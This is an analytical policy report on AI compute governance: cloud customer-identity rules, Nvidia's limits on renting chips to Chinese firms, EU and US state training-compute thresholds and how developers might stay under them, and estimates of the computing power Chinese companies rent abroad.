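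These schemes work only when developers rent their computing power. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025, the three labs that mainly use their parent companies' chips (Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI) accounted for about 3.2 million of the five leading labs' 6.1 million H100-equivalents. A rule that covered outside customers but not use within a corporate group would miss more than half of that computing power.

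Whether these rules lead users to buy their own hardware also depends on whether they are allowed to buy it. An American developer that dislikes reporting can order its own servers, but a Chinese developer that wants advanced American chips usually can't, so stricter checks are more likely to push it towards a cloud provider with looser checks or towards Chinese chips.

### Three designs that did not last

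Between October 2023 and September 2024, American officials and legislators drew up three plans for monitoring large-scale computing, which differed in who had to report and at what point.

| Design | Who had the duty | What triggered it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Anyone acquiring, developing or possessing a large cluster | 10^20 operations per second in one data center | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
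| Commerce Department proposal (January 2024) | US cloud providers, and their foreign resellers | Any foreign customer, however small; a separate report for some AI training | Not enacted |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Operators of clusters with at least 10^20 operations per second | A customer using enough computing to train a model covered by the bill | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |

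President Biden's order required anyone with a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power to the government. The duty was the same whether they used the chips themselves or rented them out, so it gave nobody a reason to switch between owning and renting. But the report alone would not have shown who was renting the chips.

The threshold was very high. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or about 50,500 at 8-bit, and the order didn't specify which precision counted. OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2023, about 103,000 H100-equivalents, would barely have reached the threshold at 16-bit precision even if it had all been in one building. The limit in the remote-access rule of November 2026 is more than a hundred times lower. Since the order counted each data center separately, a company with two sites just below the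 threshold would not have had to report either. In September 2024 BIS proposed collecting the reports every quarter, but it hadn't issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order.

The Commerce Department's proposal, by contrast, put the duties on cloud services alone. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) carried out a January 2021 executive order that was mainly about foreign hackers using American servers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), providers would have had to determine whether the people who ultimately owned each customer (its "beneficial owners") were American, then verify and store the identities of foreign customers. The checks had no minimum size, and even free trials counted as a service.

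The proposal would also have required providers to report AI training, a duty that came from Biden's 2023 order. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that a provider would have had to report a deal with a foreign person if it knew the deal could result in a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity. The Commerce Department planned to define such models later in technical standards.

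*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies, still listed the proposal as not enacted, according to a summary of a March 2025 copy. The supplier checks in the remote-access rule of November 2026 serve some of the same purposes, though mainly for data centers abroad.

SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to check any customer using enough computing to train a covered model, generally one needing more than 10^26 operations and costing over $100 million. The operator would have had to obtain the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, ask whether the customer intended to train such a model, keep records of the network addresses used, and be able to shut the customer's work down promptly. These checks would have affected very few customers. A developer using its own cluster would have had no customer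 to identify, but the bill's separate safety duties for developers would have applied whether they rented or owned their chips. California's later law on frontier AI, SB 53 of 2025, left out the duties on cluster operators.

### Who would have switched

In comments on the January 2024 proposal, the Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members include cloud providers and web-hosting companies, warned that the rule would drive users away from US providers. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, predicted that it would give an advantage to cloud providers from "foreign adversary nations" and worried that Chinese providers were already selling below cost in emerging markets. He noted that foreign providers generally don't verify identities.

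These are forecasts by groups that opposed the rule, and neither comment includes an estimate of how many customers would move. The proposal never took effect, so nobody could check the forecasts against what customers did. The forecasts also describe customers switching from an American cloud to a foreign one, so those customers would still be renting.

The coalition's cost figures help to explain why small customers would be more likely to change clouds than to buy chips. The Commerce Department estimated that an identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39. The coalition cited a 2022 survey of banks in which a single review took 31 to 210 days and cost between $500 and $4,500. For a customer that needs eight H100s for about five days, or 1,000 chip-hours, the check would add:

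- about 4 cents per chip-hour at the department's estimate,
- 50 cents at the bottom of the banks' range, and
- $4.50 at the top.

Even at $4.50 an hour, nobody would buy a $285,000 server to avoid a $4,500 check on a five-day job. The obvious alternative is a foreign cloud that requires little more than a credit card. A customer using a million chip-hours would barely notice the fee. It might well be able to buy its own cluster, but it would do so to avoid disclosure or delay rather than the fee.

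The banks' costs probably overstate what cloud providers would spend, because banks also examine where their clients' money comes from. Voci rejects the comparison with banking altogether because cloud providers lack the international standards that banks can rely on for checking identities. Without such standards, a provider may have to work out for itself how to verify a company registered in any of a hundred countries. The Chamber expected this to be hardest on small providers, which would need to set up new compliance teams.

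Privacy was the other main objection. The coalition argued that a provider would have to check everyone, including Americans, to find out which customers are foreign. It added that the definition of a cloud service was broad enough to include ordinary blogging platforms. Voci pointed to European regulators, who already worry that US agencies can obtain data on EU citizens from American cloud companies. A new store of customers' identity data would strengthen the politicians who want to keep American providers out of the European market.

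Both groups also doubted that the checks would catch anyone. They cited a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security, which had concluded in 2023 that identity checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American servers. Hackers can falsify their details or take over a legitimate customer's account, and they can abandon a server within hours. A developer training a large model can't work this way because it needs thousands of chips for weeks or months, usually under a contract negotiated with the provider's sales staff. The harder task is to establish whether the company that signed is acting on behalf of another.

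Many of the objections about cost and privacy therefore concern the lack of a threshold more than the identity checks themselves. Egan and Heim's scheme would exempt small customers from the start. Tan suggests a similar compromise for Chinese customers, with strict checks on companies that the US government has already blacklisted and an audit when a renter uses more than a certain amount of computing power.

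Tan also reports that some analysts expect foreign data center operators to replace American chips with Chinese ones if checking customers becomes too expensive. That would be difficult in the near term, since Chinese suppliers have few AI chips to spare for export.

### Whether renting gives US agencies a useful view

A government can use identity checks to learn who is renting computing power, and its intelligence agencies may be able to learn more. Tan describes this potential for surveillance as one argument against banning Chinese companies from American clouds. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the agencies collect data on foreigners from American cloud providers. They might be able to follow a Chinese developer's progress if it trained its models on an American provider's chips, but if it moved to Huawei chips in its own data center in Hangzhou, no American company would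 have records for them to request.

The argument depends on Chinese developers doing revealing work where American agencies can watch it. But in Tan's view, the risk of surveillance already leads them to prefer third countries. A company that expects surveillance can also keep its most sensitive projects at home and send the rest to an American cloud, so the agencies would see only its less sensitive work.

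The agencies might therefore lose less from a ban on all foreign rentals than it first appears, at least where the provider is a local company they have little legal power over. American companies' data centers abroad could be more useful to the agencies, especially if the exemption for US companies in Southeast Asia draws small Chinese customers to those data centers.

Tan leaves open how much the intelligence is worth, and outsiders can hardly settle this because the agencies don't publish what they learn. It is easier to assess the related argument that access gives Washington bargaining power only while Washington can still threaten to withdraw it. Tan compares access to a lever that the US government can pull only once, and notes that withdrawing it could also make Beijing speed up its own chip production. A duty to report large customers would preserve the option of withdrawing access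 and give officials some information openly, but Chinese customers would also learn exactly which providers to avoid.

### Nvidia's limits on its customers

In November 2026 Nvidia began setting conditions for companies that own its chips and rent them out. The first, which the Financial Times reported on 3 November, was the 51% minimum for non-Chinese customers mentioned earlier. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026), Nvidia's staff passed on the requirement verbally, it applied worldwide, and Nvidia did not confirm it. Two weeks later CNBC reported a limit measured in GPUs instead. According to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, Nvidia would not sell to customers that rent more than 50% of their GPUs to Chinese companies.

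Whether an operator meets the 51% requirement can depend on whether the share is measured in GPUs or revenue. Suppose an operator rents 4,000 H100s to Chinese companies at $4 an hour and 6,000 to other customers at $2.35. Chinese companies then use 40% of its GPUs but provide 53% of its revenue. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes the requirement as a share of revenue, and on that reading the operator would fail.

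If the share of GPUs counts, the same operator passes Nvidia's test with room to spare. But the 4,000 rented chips add up to

4,000 × 15,832 ≈ 63.3 million TPP,

more than five times the 12,000,000 TPP at which the US rule requires a license. If all 10,000 chips are at one site and a single Chinese company rents the 4,000, the operator could offer that company only 758 chips, or 7.6% of its fleet, without passing the limit. A small operator can have the reverse problem:

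| H100s owned | Rented to one Chinese company | Share of GPUs | Total TPP rented | Nvidia's 50% test | US limit of 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% | 63.3 million | Passes | Exceeds it 5.3 times |
| 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 9.5 million | Fails | Stays below it |

The two limits are the same for an operator with 1,516 H100s, since half of that is 758. Nvidia's test is stricter for smaller operators, and the US limit is stricter for larger ones. Because Nvidia's test uses a percentage, it allows more Chinese business as an operator grows. An operator with 10,000 chips for other customers could rent up to 10,000 more to Chinese companies and still pass, while the US limit would remain at 758.

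Some sellers soon went further than either limit. On 26 November CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that companies selling Nvidia chips had refused to supply neoclouds, smaller providers that specialize in AI computing, if they planned to rent any of the resulting capacity to Chinese companies. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, notes that neither Nvidia nor the Commerce Department immediately responded. If the practice is widespread, a neocloud that needs new chips can't use even its legal allowance of 758 chips.

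### Tracking chips whoever uses them

On 30 November Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The tool dates from 2025 and covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, a small part of the worldwide stock. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips were still there.

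This was a change of course for Nvidia, which had earlier opposed tracking devices in its chips, according to *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs* (Morales, 2026). The article adds that Fleet Intelligence gives only an approximate location. That is enough to show that someone has moved a server from Malaysia to China, but not that a customer in Shanghai is logging in to a server still in Malaysia, so location tracking helps against smuggling but can't replace customer checks. Nvidia's requirement also applies to neoclouds, but a foreign company that buys chips purely for its own use seems to fall outside it, which gives users another small reason to own their hardware.

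The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would cover both owners and renters. It would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Several lawmakers want to attach it and other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which would give the bills a better chance of passing.

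Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 12 November that a planned law would require data centers to disclose how much electricity they use and how many GPUs they import. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that he also wants to know which operators and large cloud companies are behind each site. He said some parties had rented space in Malaysian data centers, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. Counting imported chips could expose such re-exports, whether the importer meant to use the chips or rent them out.

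Electricity figures would add less. Newer chips do more computing with the same power, and a site with idle chips uses less power than its hardware could draw. Officials could notice a large mismatch between chip imports and power consumption, but they couldn't work out the number of chips from electricity use. The minister hasn't said whether operators must disclose serial numbers or whether inspectors will visit.

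The Straits Times reports that the duty will apply only to GPUs under US export controls, and that the trade ministry doesn't yet have details of the operators' customers in China. Most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients and have never had to disclose such information. The Malaysian government expects to present a data-center bill to parliament in 2027, but operators above the US limit need their American licenses by February of that year. Some may therefore have to give the US government information about their Chinese customers before Malaysian law requires them to report it at home.

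## Training-compute thresholds and the ways to stay under them

Buying its own chips lets a company avoid a cloud provider's identity check, but not a training-compute threshold. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all have such thresholds. A developer can still change how it trains to stay under them, so each law has to specify which operations count toward a model's total and which company is responsible for them.

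### What the EU counts

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the model, respect copyright law and summarize the training data. The Act doesn't state how large such a model must be, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models that generate language or turn text into images or video. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the consultation draft proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the smallest models among its examples, trained by academic groups and research non-profits, were not typical of what the Act should cover. Some models are exceptions to the threshold. A chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP is not a general-purpose model, and an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10^23 still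 counts as one.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against cyberattacks. Developers that publish their weights under a free license also lose an exemption from some of the paperwork. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve chips in advance, so they may learn this before training starts.

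Staying under 10^25 FLOP does not guarantee lighter treatment, because the Commission can designate a model below that threshold with equivalent capabilities or impact. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence and keep complying while the Commission decides.

As a general rule, the Commission counts all the computation that contributed to a model's capabilities. Its examples are more specific:

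| Activity | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later training that changes the weights | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Earlier training of weights that the developer merges or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Training a parent model whose outputs teach the new one | No |
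| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Safety tests, exploratory research and failed experiments | No |

An 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, so lower precision speeds up a training run without reducing its total operations. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

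### Three American states with one formula

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The definition does not mention synthetic data or learning from another model's outputs.

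Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or have the same controlling owner.

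New York's original RAISE Act defined large developers as those that spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Amendments replaced this with California's revenue test, which includes affiliates' revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the same 10^26 threshold, which covers the original training run and later modifications, and an exemption for universities engaged in academic research. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

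Illinois's SB 315 uses the same compute and revenue tests, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. Moving to another state doesn't exempt a developer, because the laws also cover models that users in these three states can access.

### Rented chips and the records that prove the count

The Commission's formula for estimating training compute from hardware, given earlier, does not take ownership into account. A run on 2,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% of peak speed comes to about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP whether the developer owns all the chips, rents them all, or rents half from each of two clouds. Dividing a run between suppliers might keep each rental below the US limit on remote access, but the whole run still counts toward a training threshold.

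Renting affects who holds the evidence of a training run's size. The cloud provider has billing records that show the most compute the run could have used, whereas a developer that uses its own chips holds the job logs itself.

The EU questions the developer whether it owns or rents its hardware. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 29 August 2026 to companies responsible for models, which risk fines for misleading answers. If a developer rents, its cloud provider also has invoices that could contradict those answers. A developer that wants to understate its compute therefore has a small reason to own its hardware, although employees can still report the understatement, and California's law gives them a channel to do so.

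### Smaller runs and work done after release

The simplest way to stay under a threshold is to train less. For many language models, the Commission accepts the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each training token, so a model with 100 billion weights reaches 10^25 FLOP at about 16.7 trillion tokens. A developer that had planned 18 trillion tokens could stop at 16.5 trillion, giving up 8% of the training and probably little capability. One that had planned 80 trillion would have to give up nearly four fifths, and its model would fall well behind its competitors. As with other notches, the incentive to cut back is strongest for developers that expected to end up just above the threshold, and the largest labs plan to train far above it.

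Moving work from the main run to later training doesn't help a developer stay under the thresholds. The state laws explicitly count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training favors successful attempts. The EU's rule on private synthetic data also counts the computation used to generate discarded answers, so a developer that generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten has to count all 100.

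None of the four laws counts computing done for users after release. Many models do better on hard problems if they write out long reasoning before answering. A model with 70 billion weights performs about 2.8 × 10^15 operations to produce 20,000 tokens. Ten billion answers of that length take 2.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly three times the EU's threshold for training compute. But the developer pays for the extra reasoning with every answer, and users wait longer. Extra reasoning also can't fully replace knowledge the model never learned. If the developer keeps the answers private and trains its next model on them, the EU does count the operations that produced them.

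### Learning from another model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose the larger model has 200 billion weights and took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Its developer has it write 2 trillion tokens of private training text, then trains a model with 30 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens, including that text:

- Generating the text takes 2 × 200 billion × 2 trillion = 8 × 10^23 FLOP.
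- Training the smaller model takes 6 × 30 billion × 10 trillion = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

The smaller model's total is 2.6 × 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the EU threshold. The 5 × 10^25 operations used to train its teacher don't count toward that total. The smaller model will usually do worse on tasks that the generated text didn't cover, and somebody has to train a stronger model first. Distillation therefore helps companies catch up more than it helps them advance the frontier.

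Distilling one's own model is legally riskier. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the large initial run as part of the same model's life cycle, and it names distillation as one of the techniques that make models hard to tell apart. It could therefore treat the smaller version as part of the larger model, subject to the same duties, despite the smaller version's low compute count. That argument is much weaker if an unrelated company did the distilling.

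New York's original law addressed the problem by defining frontier models to include those made through knowledge distillation as well as large-scale training, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* indicates that a distilled model needed similar capabilities and computing costs above $5 million to qualify. The example above would cost roughly $4.3 million at the H100 contract price of March 2026 and 40% of peak speed, so it would have fallen below that limit too. In summarizing the amended definition, Morrison Foerster and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* mention only the number of operations.

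### A modified model and the one-third test

A company can also start from weights that another developer has published. Under the EU guidelines, it normally becomes responsible for the modified version as a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

Suppose the original model has 100 billion weights and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens, which took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A third of that is 4 × 10^24. A hospital software company continues the training with 500 billion tokens of medical text:

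6 × 100 billion × 500 billion = 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

That is 2.5% of the original, or about nine days of computing on 1,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed. To pass the one-third mark, the company would have to run those chips for almost four months. It would then take on the systemic-risk duties, because the original model already had systemic-risk status.

If a company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, the Commission uses the relevant legal threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model, this sets the limit at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. If the original actually took 10^26, a limit based on that figure would be ten times higher. Companies that modify a model without knowing its training compute can therefore have much less room than those that know it.

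The test works less well when the original model is just below the systemic-risk threshold. If that model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and another company adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the second company normally doesn't become responsible for the model, because its addition is only 22% of the original compute, less than one third. If the original developer had done the extra training itself, the Commission would have counted both amounts together. Splitting the training between companies need not sacrifice much capability, although the second company has to accept the original model's design and most of its training choices. The second company can't rely on this gap completely, since the one-third test is only indicative and the Commission can designate individual models.

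California has no one-third test. Its count for a model includes the original run, so a model of 9 × 10^25 operations becomes a frontier model if a second company adds 2 × 10^25. It is less clear whether the second company becomes a frontier developer, because the definition refers to computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". On a literal reading, the second company has used far too little computing power to qualify. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* that preceded the signed act refers to training a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". This wording makes it easier to argue that the original run counts against the second company too.

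### Putting the work in a smaller company

In the EU, a large company can't lighten its duties by giving the training to a small subsidiary, because the 10^25 threshold doesn't depend on a company's size. If a company has another firm develop a model and then offers the model under its own name, the first company is responsible.

The American revenue test also counts a parent company's revenue. A subsidiary that trains a frontier model is a large frontier developer if its parent earns $2 billion a year, even if the subsidiary itself has no income. An independent start-up with no income is not, so separating a lab completely from its parent could take it out of the category without making its models less capable. But the parent would have to give up control of the lab, which is a large sacrifice to avoid a safety framework.

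The test counts revenue but not investment, so a new lab could raise $5 billion, sell nothing and train a model above 10^26 operations while owing only the basic duties. New York's abandoned spending test, which had a $100 million limit, would probably have covered that lab. At 16-bit precision and 40% of peak speed, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours, which cost roughly $165 million at the March 2026 contract price.

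California's definitions mention affiliates only in connection with revenue. If one subsidiary performs 6 × 10^25 operations on a model and a sister company adds 5 × 10^25, the model passes the threshold, but each company could argue that it has not used that much computing power. A regulator could reply that one was acting for the other. The EU guidelines leave less room for this argument because they include work done on a developer's behalf.

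### Whether training runs cluster below the lines

The available counts include only models above the thresholds, so they can't show whether models cluster just below 10^25 or 10^26. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number of models above 10^26 at a handful and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU's 10^25 threshold within months.

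If these forecasts are right, the thresholds aren't holding back developers in general, though some mid-sized developers may still have made their training runs smaller to stay under them. At the same contract price, renting H100s for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $16.5 million, so compliance costs of $1 million would add 6%. For a run a hundred times larger, the same amount would add about 0.06%.

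Better data would be hard to get. The Commission keeps developers' reports confidential and accepts estimates accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 may have used up to 1.17 × 10^25. Outsiders have to estimate from chip counts and training times, which many companies don't publish. An error of a factor of two would obscure any gap at the threshold.

A fall in training compute doesn't prove that a developer is avoiding a threshold either. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, and it gave commercial and technical reasons, not legal ones. If a developer can improve a smaller model more cheaply through later training than through a larger initial run, its total compute may drop even if there is no threshold. A convincing study would have to show that models began to cluster just below a threshold after the law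 was announced, and that they don't cluster in the same way at values without legal significance, such as 3 × 10^25.

### Compute as a first filter

The main argument for a compute threshold is that a developer can apply it before the model exists. Nobody can test an untrained model for dangerous abilities, but the developer knows roughly how many chips it has reserved and for how long. Training compute also combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one number, which outsiders can sometimes check against bills or purchases. A threshold spares most small developers from running expensive evaluations just to learn that the law doesn't apply to them.

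The first argument against compute thresholds is that training compute measures effort, and the European Commission itself calls it an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. In one of the Commission's examples, a language model with 3.8 billion weights, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP and falls below the 10^23 threshold. In another, a model with only 600 million weights took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP and lies above the threshold, because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. Training compute doesn't indicate which of the two is more capable, and it doesn't account for better data, improved training methods, distillation or long reasoning after release. These omissions matter more as developers learn to get the same performance from fewer operations.

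Critics disagree about whether thresholds should rise or fall. France and Germany wanted a higher EU threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. A higher threshold fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones of its time, so a leading model stops qualifying as the frontier advances. California defines catastrophic risk by fixed harms, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. A model that can give such help remains dangerous after better ones appear, and efficiency gains make it possible to build one with less compute. On that view, raising the threshold every few years would exempt the models that the law was meant to cover.

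Some of these errors are tolerable if the threshold is only a first filter and somebody examines the cases it gets wrong. The EU lets developers of harmless models above the line rebut the presumption, though not by pointing to their own safeguards. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio have backed a revised threshold together with a rebuttal mechanism. The Commission can also designate models below the line, which addresses the opposite error and makes it less attractive to stop just below 10^25, but this depends on officials finding the right models. Test scores could help them, and the Commission has left open adding benchmarks to its criteria.

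According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), review of the compute threshold was a priority on an internal Commission list in early 2026, while the criteria for systemic risk were among the items that might wait. By April the Commission hadn't committed to changing the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's own definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. Compute does well on both criteria. A capability test would be better at identifying the dangerous models, but developers would have the result only after training.

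## How much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad

The European Commission can ask a developer how much computation went into a model, but nobody collects a comparable figure for the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Researchers estimate it from news reports, company filings, tender documents and information about individual data centers. Most central estimates for 2026 are around one million H100-equivalents, but the ranges are wide and the estimates don't all count the same thing.

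### The count of April 2026

In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated how many AI chips Chinese companies could use, including those they had bought, those they had smuggled and those they could only reach over a network. It put remote access at about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, or 36% of the roughly 2.8 million total. Its range for remote access was 600,000 to 1.8 million.

The figure came from a Monte Carlo simulation, which here adds up quantities that nobody knows exactly. The analyst gives each quantity a range of possible values. A program then draws a random value from every range, calculates the total, and repeats this many thousands of times. The median of these totals is the estimate, and their spread shows how uncertain it is.

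ChinaTalk began with dedicated clusters that Chinese companies had built abroad. The largest unknown was ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. ChinaTalk also gave ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia. The range for the start-up INF Tech was narrow because its chip count was confirmed. ChinaTalk based the ranges for data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia on tender documents and other reports.

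The simulation then applied a multiplier to allow for undiscovered access. If one draw had 700,000 H100-equivalents at known sites and a multiplier of 1.4, its total would be 980,000. A multiplier of 2 would raise that to 1.4 million. The multiplier is the weakest assumption in the count because no observation can settle it. Once somebody finds evidence of a hidden rental, that rental belongs among the known sites. ChinaTalk's analyst had heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing neoclouds for capacity, but couldn't find out how many neoclouds had agreed.

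The starting point also makes the figure broader than rental. If a Chinese company builds a cluster in Malaysia with its own chips, its engineers in Beijing can use them remotely without the company renting anything.

Press reports suggest that Chinese developers use this compute for large training runs. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, cites Financial Times sources who said that both companies were training their latest language models in Singapore, Malaysia and other countries. ChinaTalk doubted that such training was possible because of the delay over long distances, but distance matters little for training, as explained earlier.

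### A second estimate, from demand

A companion article by ChinaTalk approached the total from the other side, by estimating how much work Chinese AI systems do. Its author and the author of the supply count compared results only after they had finished, and both had arrived at about 2.8 million. The demand estimate has four steps:

- Serving users keeps the equivalent of about 237,000 H100s running continuously.
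- Chips in service process requests about 55% of the time, so this work needs some 431,000 installed chips.
- Training takes about 298 million chip-hours a year. A training chip works about 2,336 hours a year, which adds another 128,000 chips.
- These 558,000 or so chips make up the minimum. Dividing by 20%, the assumed share of the whole fleet at work at any moment, gives 2.8 million.

The total depends mostly on the percentage used in the last division. At 10% it would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The author chose 20% based on conversations with other people and the range they usually propose.

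The last step also appears to allow for idle time twice. The 558,000 chips already include those waiting for requests or for the next training run. If only a fifth of all chips are working at any moment, the calculation should divide the number that are working. That number is 237,000 for serving users plus, averaged over the year, about 34,000 for training:

(237,000 + 34,000) / 0.20 ≈ 1.4 million.

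On that reading the demand estimate is half the supply estimate, and the agreement between them disappears.

The demand method gives no separate figure for rented compute, because a chatbot needs the same number of operations wherever its chips are. One could estimate the rented part by subtracting the chips that Chinese companies hold at home, about 1.8 million by ChinaTalk's supply count, from total demand. If total demand is about 2.8 million chips, that leaves about one million. But total demand could be anywhere between 1.9 and 5.6 million, so the remainder could be anywhere between 0.1 and 3.8 million.

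### Bounds instead of a single estimate

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated the most computing power Chinese companies could rent and how much they reportedly do rent, which avoided the need for a multiplier. The upper bound starts with the 20 million or so H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves 16 million. Subtracting what the American frontier labs use leaves about 11 million, and a closer look at Nvidia's remaining customers reduces this to about 9 million.

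The upper bound of 9 million rules out very little, because Chinese companies could reach it only by renting every commercially available chip, leaving none for other customers. King's lower bound of 670,000 is the sum of the rentals that journalists and researchers have reported. King thinks the real number is probably close to this if the reports are accurate. It could be lower, because a reported cluster may be unfinished or a signed contract may fall through.

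In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese companies had remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents that year, out of 4.6 million in all. It forecast that they would have remote access to 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027. The totals include Chinese-made chips, legal imports and smuggled chips. These figures come from ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian account of the study.

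Other accounts of the study differ slightly. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026), a Brazilian news report, gives the rented share as 24%, rising to 31%, with three quarters of the data centers in Southeast Asia. The Business Times' *US chip controls to hit Asean data centre boom*, citing the bank Natixis, gives the same figures as 23%, 32% and about two thirds. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty of the estimate. A bigger weakness is that the think tank made its 2027 forecast before the remote-access rule of November.

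### Why the share fell but the quantity did not

By November 2026, ChinaTalk had a new model in which rented compute made up only about a fifth of the Chinese total. Among compute that could train the most advanced models, which excludes clusters of 2,000 chips or fewer, the rented share was a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk warns that its numbers are "illustrative, not gospel".

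If 1.2 million is a third of the compute usable for frontier training, the total usable for frontier training is about 3.6 million. If nearly all rented compute is in large clusters, 1.2 million is also a fifth of all compute, so the overall total is about 6 million. On that assumption, rented compute is 17% higher than in the April count, while all other compute has grown from 1.8 million to about 4.8 million, half of which isn't usable for frontier training.

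Chinese statistics suggest that some of this growth was real. China's AI computing power reached 2,592 exaflops (here, an exaflop is 10^18 operations per second) at the end of September 2026, 146% more than a year before, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*, a Bulgarian report from a computing conference in Hunan. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports a forecast of almost the same level for the year, but with slower growth.

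The precision behind the 2,592 exaflops isn't stated, so the figure could mean about 2.6 million H100s at 16 bits or 1.3 million at 8 bits. Even the higher number is well below 4.8 million, although the official statistics may leave out smuggled chips. Part of the apparent jump since April therefore probably comes from the change of model. The 36% and 20% shares can't be used to measure a trend.

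ChinaTalk also drew on Epoch AI's tracking of individual data centers. From January to October 2026, sites with probably Chinese tenants in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam added about 0.7 million H100-equivalents. About 94% of the tracked overseas compute linked to Chinese tenants was at three Johor sites: DayOne's Nusajaya and Kempas centers and Bridge Data Centres' MY06. Most of the rest was at an Oracle site on Batam.

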